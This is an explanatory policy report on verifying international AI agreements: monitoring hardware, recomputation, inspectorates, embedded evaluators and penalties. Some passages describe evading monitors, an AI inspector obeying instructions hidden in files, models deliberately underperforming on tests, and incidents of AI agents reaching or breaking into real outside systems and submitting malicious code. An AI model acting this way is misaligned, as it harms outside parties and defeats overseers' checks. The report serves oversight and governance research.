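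Cryptography may eventually make the isolated computers unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can prove that a model produced a certain output without revealing the model's weights. These proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But inspectors need only a sample, and Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of a 200,000-chip fleet's requests broke the rule. A model 100 times larger would require about 1,000 chips for the same result. Most zero-knowledge systems still reveal the structure of the model, and the problem of reproducing a chip's rounding inside a proof remains unsolved.

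### Sealed equipment and security features in chips

Taps and slow links don't alter the AI chips. A more direct method would attach a small monitoring processor to each chip, inside a sealed case that shows signs of tampering or even destroys the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the chip can communicate with.

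It would be very hard to build a monitoring processor that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components, and that the change is hard to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya would therefore use seals only alongside guards, cameras and random inspections.

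Some AI chips already have useful security features. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data while the chip is processing it. A chip with these features could sign a log of its own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this approach offers the greatest transparency but has severe security problems, and that states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. As with location checks, each government would also have to trust features that the other country's companies designed.

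Chips also report simple measurements, such as their temperature, power use and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, without access to code, weights or data and without noticeably slowing the chips. They tested nine chip models and twenty ways of disguising training, and their program distinguished training from other work with 98 percent accuracy. Against evaders who knew exactly how it worked, the program still detected 88 percent of attempts to retrain a whole model, but only 43 percent of attempts that used a lighter method.

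The lower figures apply to a treaty, because each government would insist on examining the program used to judge its data centres. An owner who controls the software could also report false measurements. This method is therefore better for deciding where to look more closely than for proving compliance.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips, trace cables, examine seals or check that nobody has bypassed a tap or reconnected a slow link. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But inspectors can't see what a server is computing by standing beside it, and their visits may expose secrets.

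Inspectors can also learn from interviewing staff. Some engineers would have to know if the log of a large training run was false, and separate interviews might reveal contradictions in their accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers interviews relatively simple but of uncertain value, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they can lie.

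### Three designs compared

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. They find that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to verify, for both technical and political reasons. They add that research and policy decisions made now could lower the cost of verification later.

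The Oxford findings are encouraging partly because they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can divide training among many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. But they also conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations if they had to start today.

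In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers at the American think tank RAND and elsewhere propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

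| Design | Main method | What both sides have to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Harack and colleagues) | Special-purpose hardware in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks | The jointly verified data centre | A few years of serious effort |
| RAND (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Six overlapping layers | Depends on the layer | Staff-based layers soonest; the technical ones are likely to have ways around them until research advances |
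| MIRI (Cankaya) | Taps and random recomputation | Simple optical parts and physical security | A working draft that aims for installation within weeks or months |

The MIRI design is the most attractive for an agreement that has to start soon. It needs no new AI chips, and Cankaya wants it to add less than 10 percent to the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. But the short installation time is only a design goal, and the draft leaves important questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and what to do when the computers produce conflicting results. RAND's staff-based layers could provide some evidence in the meantime.

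All three proposals describe verification as achievable, but they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND studies, and Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also contributed to the Oxford study, commented on Cankaya's draft. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a successful test would be.

### Prototypes and attacks on them

So far, engineers have tested individual parts more than complete systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, still being built, that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also mentions that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

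Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding project. The start-up is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The equipment is supposed to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent, and to detect if somebody moves the chips or exceeds the traffic limit. Over 18 months, a team chosen by the institute will try to fake locations, falsify power readings, send hidden traffic and tamper with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing.

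Power readings with a 10 percent error would not be accurate enough on their own for the accounting described above. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could conceal three training runs of 10^25 operations every 90 days. The readings could therefore only supplement other evidence, such as recomputed samples.

Lucid Computing has not yet published results from these attacks, and says that its system is not good enough for a treaty. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of those in a frontier data centre, and nobody has worked out how to install and inspect the equipment for 100,000. Lucid also cites a progress report by Amodo, which found that work to secure the recomputing machines, install taps and provide physical security was all behind schedule. Attack tests on recomputation had not begun. Governments could pay for many more such tests now, without first agreeing on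 any limit.

### Which rules are easy to check

A complete shutdown would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can see whether machines are running. A limit on total compute is also fairly easy to check if it is high enough that small sites would take months to reach it. A site with 1,000 H100s, for example, needs about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations, even if its owner falsifies the log. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites and on small ones that might work together. They would also need to know which model each training run started from, so that a developer could not divide a forbidden run into several permitted ones.

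A rule that allows inference but no training requires more evidence. Recomputation suits this rule well, because the host can register the weights of the permitted models and inspectors can rerun sampled work to check that each output came from one of them. If somebody secretly trained a model further, its outputs would no longer match.

A limit on reinforcement learning is harder to check because much of this training looks like ordinary use. If developers may not train at all, inspectors can use recomputation to detect changed weights. If developers may train up to a threshold, the treaty must first specify whether the model's practice attempts count towards it. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out unsuccessful attempts that the developer never trains on. Inspectors would then have to trace which outputs became training material, perhaps months after the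 model produced them.

If developers must test models before use, inspectors can confirm that a developer tested the same model it later released by comparing hashes of the weights. They could also run one agreed test program on isolated computers, which would address the complaint that laboratories' perplexity scores are not comparable. Designing reliable tests is harder, and Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. An authentic result is of little use if the test misses the danger or the model deliberately performs badly.

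A ban on automated AI research would probably be the hardest rule to verify. An engineer might use an approved model to improve a company's website, then use it to improve the company's training methods. The weights, chips and amount of compute could be identical in both cases, so inspectors would have to understand what the work was for. Cankaya considers the use of permitted models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. This is a problem for Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement and for Amodei's waiting period.

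AI systems could carry out these inspections. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which the model Claude read measurements from chips and judged whether they came from training or inference. In one proposed protocol, an AI inspector would read private files and could answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This would limit how much confidential information gets out, but the inspector could still misjudge an experiment's purpose or follow instructions hidden in the files.

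### Attackers with capable AI

Verification equipment would also have to withstand governments that use advanced AI to attack it. Cankaya expects them to rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment and to use one on the real equipment only once it works reliably. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders. Keeping the methods secret would not solve this, because the governments under inspection have to know how the methods work.

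Engineers may be able to correct a software flaw within days, but a flaw in silicon remains until somebody replaces the part. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can patch certain kinds of sabotage after a chip has left the factory. Two rival governments would also have to examine every repair, since an update could introduce a new vulnerability. For complicated equipment such as AI chips and their software, capable AI may well find flaws faster than the two sides can agree on how to fix them.

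Simple equipment has a better chance of resisting attack. Cankaya wants taps with fixed circuits and no software, which leaves attackers little to exploit. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, a method called formal verification. One experimental device that checks another processor's output took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make such a proof realistic, and AI can help write these proofs. But a proof of the design doesn't rule out secret changes to the chip at the factory, and the computers that repeat whole AI jobs can never be so simple.

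Defenders also benefit from the violator's need for secrecy, because every attempt must go undetected. Suppose a violator can defeat each of three independent layers 90 percent of the time. It defeats all three 73 percent of the time, and its chance of getting away with ten attempts is only 4 percent. But if rehearsal raises its success rate against each layer to 99 percent, its chance of getting away with all ten rises to 74 percent. The layers also may not be independent if one AI system can find flaws in all of them.

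Inspectors can re-examine stored records later with better software, so a violator has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. This is a useful deterrent against a state that expects to be held to account later, but a much weaker one against a state that could gain a decisive advantage before anyone checks the records again.

Checks that rely on staff fail for different reasons than checks that rely on equipment. AI that finds a flaw in a network tap does not make the engineers who know about a secret project any more likely to keep it secret. Governments would therefore do well to keep staff interviews and whistleblower protections even after the equipment becomes reliable, especially since these measures could begin years before then.

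## Who inspects, and what national regulators contribute

Foreign inspectors who conduct interviews, check cables and recompute samples under an agreement could not start from nothing at every site, so they would depend on records that companies keep and national regulators collect. Nuclear inspections already work this way. A reactor operator counts its uranium and reports to a national authority, which passes the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check them.

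### From a company's log to a foreign government

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Its log records about 10^25 operations, the chips involved and a hash of the finished weights. A licensing law would make the developer announce the run beforehand and keep the log. The national regulator could then check the log against the data centre's invoice, which should show 7.2 million chip-hours, and the power company's meter, which should show about 10,800 megawatt-hours. A developer that reported only half the operations, to stay below a compute threshold, would have to explain why its chips had run at half their usual efficiency.

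The regulator would give the inspecting body the site, dates, chip-hours and hash from each declaration, without any code. The inspecting body would pick some declarations at random, visit the sites and check the original records. Other governments might receive only its conclusion, for instance that the declared work accounts for 97 percent of the chip time. That conclusion is of little use to them unless the inspectors can examine the company's own records, not just the regulator's summary.

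*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how domestic rules could grow into such a system. Companies would first tell their government about planned training runs, security measures, large data centres and big cloud jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. Later they might need approval before a large run, and auditors would receive regular reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would check the national systems, and countries without a certified one could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, which is far too slow for an emergency pause.

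Old records can be valuable even if nobody knew what to look for when they were made. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its model Claude had gained access to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts. The company found these in August while gathering material for the evaluators at METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review those, but found nothing else as serious. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have found the January case. A rival government would still object that Claude had reviewed its own conduct.

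Incident reports help a regulator decide where to look, but only if companies have to file them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Foreign governments can't count on a lawsuit to learn of such cases, so a treaty would have to require regulators to share incident reports.

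Some countries have no regulator that could supply any of this. Malaysia's trade minister did not know who was importing AI chips. In such a country, inspectors would have no register to check and no official who could demand a data centre's logs. They could find hardware through satellite images and exporters' records, but not learn how anyone had used it. The country would need a licensing office before inspections could achieve much. The office could be small, since a country with a dozen large data centres has at most a dozen operators to license.

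### Four models for an inspecting body

Rivals can inspect each other or let an international organisation do it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Two-party treaties relied on mutual inspection 95 percent of the time, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in almost half of cases. They point out that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

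These are the main precedents, with approximate staff and budget figures:

| Model | Right of access | Staff and money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (United States and Russia) | 18 short-notice inspections a year for each side | Each country's own inspectors | 328 inspections by 2020, none after that; expired in February 2026 |
| IAEA | Regular visits to declared nuclear sites, with wider access in countries that accept an additional protocol | 275 inspectors; €150 million a year for safeguards | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991; caught a false North Korean declaration in 1992 |
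| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine visits to declared plants; challenge inspections anywhere | 100 inspectors; €80 million a year | Confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria had not declared everything |
| Nuclear test ban organisation (CTBTO) | Worldwide sensors; inspections only once the treaty is in force | 300 staff; $130 million a year | Detected all six of North Korea's announced tests |

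New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and is the closest model for a deal between Washington and Beijing alone. Inspectors could choose a base at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. The quota of 18 inspections a year was adequate for a few dozen bases, but China might have far more data centres to declare. If American inspectors visited 18 out of 100 sites at random each year, each site would have an 82 percent chance of not being visited that year. Mutual inspection also depends on tolerable relations between the two countries. Visits stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

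Rivals have accepted closer scrutiny than that. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Permanent teams at each side's largest data centres could guard the network taps and count chips without using up an inspection quota.

The IAEA has the most experience of checking what countries report. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and its safeguards budget would buy only about 5,000 H100 chips, so money should not be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate. But the IAEA has the least authority in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

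The OPCW is a better model in this respect, because both countries accept the same inspections as everyone else, and it routinely visits private chemical plants. But AI engineers cost more to hire than chemists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and those of senior engineers at frontier companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors even $1 million each would exceed the OPCW's whole budget. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, a rule that an AI inspectorate should avoid. Chemical inspectors mostly look for particular substances, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether a model is dangerous, so they would be better off checking for compliance with a simple compute limit.

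The test ban organisation has a network of 337 planned stations and laboratories that monitor for underground and underwater explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of them operate, although the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China signed it but did not ratify it. AI produces nothing like a shock wave that can be detected across borders. Electricity and cloud data have to come from the country being monitored, which may falsify them, so a similar network for AI would need meters that foreigners could check.

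### Which nuclear tools carry over

Copying a whole institution may be unnecessary. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes, and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The study asked how technically complex each tool would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. It discusses three tools in detail:

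- A database of open sources has high feasibility. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
- Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility. Developers already publish documents about new models and could add incidents, compute use and the results of outside audits.
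- Full inventories have low feasibility for now. Data centre operators would have to list their chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment confidentially, which requires an international body with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how well it would catch violators, who can leave a secret data centre out of their press releases and voluntary reports. The inventory is the hardest of the three to obtain, but it is the only one that could reveal missing chips. The IAEA compares what a state declares with the agency's own inspections and with outside information, and a public database would be most useful as part of a similar comparison.

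### The inspection that nobody requests

Routine visits cover declared sites. Treaties often also let a member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one at any site in another member state, and the accused state may not refuse. No member has used this right in almost three decades, even though several governments believed Syria had kept part of its arsenal.

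Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence. The suspect may also retaliate with accusations of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great power as a patron. With AI, the violator might itself be the great power, and a country like Malaysia would be unlikely to accuse its largest trading partner.

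Inspectors can also act on their own evidence. In 1992 IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites, without waiting for another country to accuse North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the agency had still established that something was wrong.

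Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose making this kind of action automatic. A global monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important sites, and members could still request inspections. The treaty would forbid members to interfere with each other's national technical means. All ten examples of this protection in the database come from two-party treaties.

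This proposal deals with governments' reluctance to accuse one another, but much depends on the threshold that triggers an inspection. Suppose the network checks 500 large data centres once a week, or 26,000 times a year. If 0.1 percent of those checks raise a false alarm, inspectors will make 26 pointless visits a year. If 1 percent do, they will make 260, or one every working day. A high threshold would avoid this, but a careful violator could stay just below it. Governments would therefore fight over the threshold as hard as they now fight over individual accusations, though they would do so before anybody was under suspicion.

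### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to an AI company, are a new kind of inspector and have already begun work. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The comparison makes both companies look more closely supervised than they are, because an evaluator depends on a contract with the company, whereas a bank supervisor works for the state and can demand documents.

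Anthropic gives the evaluator METR fairly generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or model architecture. The company can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval before it publishes.

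Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it.

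OpenAI has kept more control. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI can often approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team may speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell the public when OpenAI refuses.

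In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects but judged that they fell well short of Altman's promise. None of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a treaty inspector would want to know first. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted.

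### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what capable outsiders can learn. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough and less because of its safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

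The reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning and compare its public account with its internal one. But they worked only from the internal report, so they could not establish whether it included everything relevant. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but readers learned less about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning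 threshold. METR could publish that uncomfortable conclusion, but a foreign government would have to take much of the reasoning behind it on trust.

Even companies that cooperate produce more material than a small team can read. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A permanent inspectorate would have more time but also more companies to examine.

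### Why a rival would believe them

Beijing has little reason to trust six Americans chosen by an American company, however honest they are, and Washington would be just as sceptical of evaluators chosen by DeepSeek. Evaluators might be too friendly to the company, or a government might press them to stay silent about a secret programme. Using evaluators with no ties to the company solves only the first problem.

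National regulators would not automatically be more credible. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls against China. The new department in the Sanders-Casar bill would be part of the executive branch, under the president. Formal independence offers only limited reassurance, since Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The commission has since opened an investigation into AI companies, but a foreign government could reasonably wonder how far it would pursue a company the president wanted to protect.

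Chinese regulators have even less independence. China makes providers of public chatbots submit safety assessments, but the rule exempts models not offered to the public. Enforcement tends to follow the Communist Party's priorities, and local officials may protect companies that bring jobs and prestige. In the 2010s officials in Hebei under-reported industrial pollution and disabled air monitors, until Beijing sent in its own inspection teams. Officials in a province with a successful AI laboratory would face the same temptation. China's civilian nuclear industry is a more encouraging example, because IAEA inspectors work there alongside regulators who also answer to the Party.

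An agreement should therefore work even if the regulators are not independent. Under MIRI's design for data centres, both governments receive the hashes directly, so a regulator could not quietly replace a record. Each side could also place its own experts in the other's evaluation teams. States would probably insist on a right to reject individual inspectors, as they can with the IAEA. That right can be abused. In 2023, Iran used it to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A treaty could limit each country to a few rejections a year and require it to accept a replacement within days.

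Foreign experts would make the problem of trade secrets worse. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need the same details of its training method that a competitor would like to steal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant can cover sensitive equipment and restrict what inspectors analyse, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. AI inspections could limit access similarly, with foreign inspectors checking chip-hours and hashes while domestic evaluators examine training methods and report only whether a model passed an agreed test. This would work well for a compute limit, but it would be much less convincing for a ban on automated AI research, where the evidence is in the secret details that foreign inspectors wouldn't see.

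### Votes and vetoes

Governments also have to decide who can order or stop an inspection. A superpower would like a veto, but could use it to block every inspection of its own sites. On the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, no country has a veto and most decisions need only a simple majority. But once the Board refers a case to the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto action there.

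The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties handle inspection requests in opposite ways. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51, so it fails if 22 members oppose it or abstain. For AI, the chemical rule seems clearly better, because a superpower could much more easily persuade 22 members to oppose an inspection or abstain than persuade 31 to vote against it. The chemical rule would also work well with automatic triggers, since inspectors could set out while the council was still debating.

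The United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. A compromise could give them a veto over new limits and the budget, but not over inspections. They might accept this if every inspection followed the same confidentiality rules and each country could inspect the other equally often.

### What existing bodies can do

No existing international body has the power to inspect a data centre for AI violations. The national AI security institutes have the most relevant skills. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that in 2024 the two companies agreed to let the US institute, now CAISI, examine major models before and after release, and that the institute planned to share suggested safety improvements with its British counterpart. These institutes could train inspectors and write common test procedures. They would also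 need better containment, because in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test at the British institute.

Institutes from about ten governments belong to an international network that has run joint tests of AI models. Belfield suggests the network could gradually develop into an international agency. Such an agency would be better suited to a testing standard among allies than to a deal with China, which is not a member of the network.

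The United Nations includes almost every country but has little power over AI. Its 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections, summarises research on AI's risks and benefits. A separate Global Dialogue lets governments discuss policy. The panel could help settle technical questions, such as how quickly a compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve, but neither body can demand a company's records. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation is unlikely to gain that power, since Beijing has presented it as a forum for development and common rules, not inspection. The United States would probably not admit inspectors who reported to an organisation in Shanghai either.

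Research on verification would be an easier place to begin. Krawec proposes an international initiative, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD, to develop reporting formats and methods of measuring compute, and would like the United States and China to work on it together. That would be awkward to arrange through the OECD because China is not a member. The two countries' technical institutes could start outside the OECD by inspecting the same small test cluster and comparing their findings.

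## What follows a violation

Inspectors may find that a country has broken an AI agreement, but governments decide what happens next. They may have to decide quickly, because a forbidden training run can be over in three months. Nuclear disputes have moved much more slowly. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for failures dating back to 2019, according to an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. The board then took 15 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

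### From a signal to a finding

Suppose a government starts a secret 90-day training run. After 30 days, a rival notices new cooling equipment at an undeclared site and unexplained purchases of transformers. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, the case might go through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and explanation | The suspected government answers its accuser | 5 days | 35 |
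| Order to inspect | Executive Council, by consensus | 3 days (assumed) | 38 |
| Access to the site | The suspected government | 24 hours | 39 |
| Inspection and analysis | Inspectors whom both governments have approved | 10 days (assumed) | 49 |
| Finding and penalty | Executive Council | 7 days (assumed) | 56 |

This would be very fast for arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the procedure, gives a government ten days just to answer a complaint. Even so, almost two thirds of the run would be over before the Council chose a penalty, leaving 34 days for the penalty to work.

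The Council is the weak point because its first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft lets any member act on credible evidence and face the Council's review afterwards, but a blocked inspection might push a rival straight to sabotage. The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would avoid this problem.

A government could also use the 24 hours before inspectors arrive to erase a model from its chips. Removing the chips would be harder, because other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

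After a violation is found, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Restoring the agreement would depend mostly on controlling the chips, because even if a violator hands over the weights of a forbidden model, nobody can prove that it kept no copy.

The violator also needs to know that the penalties will end. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly visited its declared nuclear sites but missed a secret programme to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets. Inspectors with much wider powers discovered it after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks taking the equipment away. The inspectors then dismantled the programme, helped by an almost complete trade embargo. But American presidents suggested that sanctions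 would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, which gave him little reason to cooperate fully.

### The cost of a false accusation

An accuser may mistake innocent activity for a violation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. If American officials mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotaged it, China might retaliate.

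The evidence a government needs before it acts should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent country, B the benefit of acting against a guilty one, and q the probability of guilt. Acting is worthwhile on average if q × B is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

q > F / (F + B).

Suppose B is 100. If a mistaken inspection does 1 unit of harm, a 1 percent chance of guilt is enough to justify it. If a mistaken airstrike does 900 units of harm, the attacker should be at least 90 percent sure. A mistaken inspection does in fact do far less harm than a mistaken airstrike. If it idled 100,000 H100s for a week, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, the owner would lose about $34 million.

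Governments sometimes act before inspectors finish. In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of hiding banned weapons. Inspectors returned that November, found no active programmes and asked for a few more months. The invasion began in March 2003, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

### Penalties against a 90-day run

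Once governments are convinced of a violation, they can choose among responses of increasing severity:

| Response | Effect on a run already under way | Against a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Closing foreign cloud accounts | Stops rented computing the same day | Weak if it has enough chips at home |
| Ending chip sales and maintenance | Almost none within three months | Slows later projects |
| Shutting down chips remotely | Stops them at once or when a licence expires | Works only if it has accepted such chips |
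| Releasing partners from their limits | Does not stop the run, but reduces its advantage | Probably the main sanction |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Usually too slow | Painful, but it can retaliate |
| Cyber operations | Can interrupt the run within hours if prepared | Possible, with a risk of escalation |
| Military force | Can destroy a known site within hours | Could lead to nuclear war |

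Withholding spare parts would achieve little at first. At the failure rate Meta reported for its own chips, a cluster of 3,200 H100s would have about 65 faults in 90 days. Even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, the violator could still finish almost on time.

Remote shutdown would be much faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking a violator's computing licences or making its chips deactivate themselves. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, though they left these out of their draft. A shutdown would be a strong penalty even against a great power, but both sides would first have to install the switches and trust that no hacker could use them to shut down a country's hospitals and businesses.

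Governments can impose financial sanctions within days, but the target may endure them for years, far longer than a training run takes. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves soon after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia was still fighting three years later. Iran made an interim nuclear deal in November 2013, 16 months after a European oil embargo took full effect.

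China and the United States can also hurt anyone who sanctions them. When Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets. Within about five weeks, the two countries agreed to cut most of their new tariffs. Either country could also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

### Leaving the agreement

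A country facing penalties may prefer to leave the agreement. North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the 90-day notice period ended. In January 2003, after expelling inspectors, it announced that it needed only one more day to leave. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea under Resolution 1718 in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test and nearly four years after it left. The sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, though this has made little practical difference.

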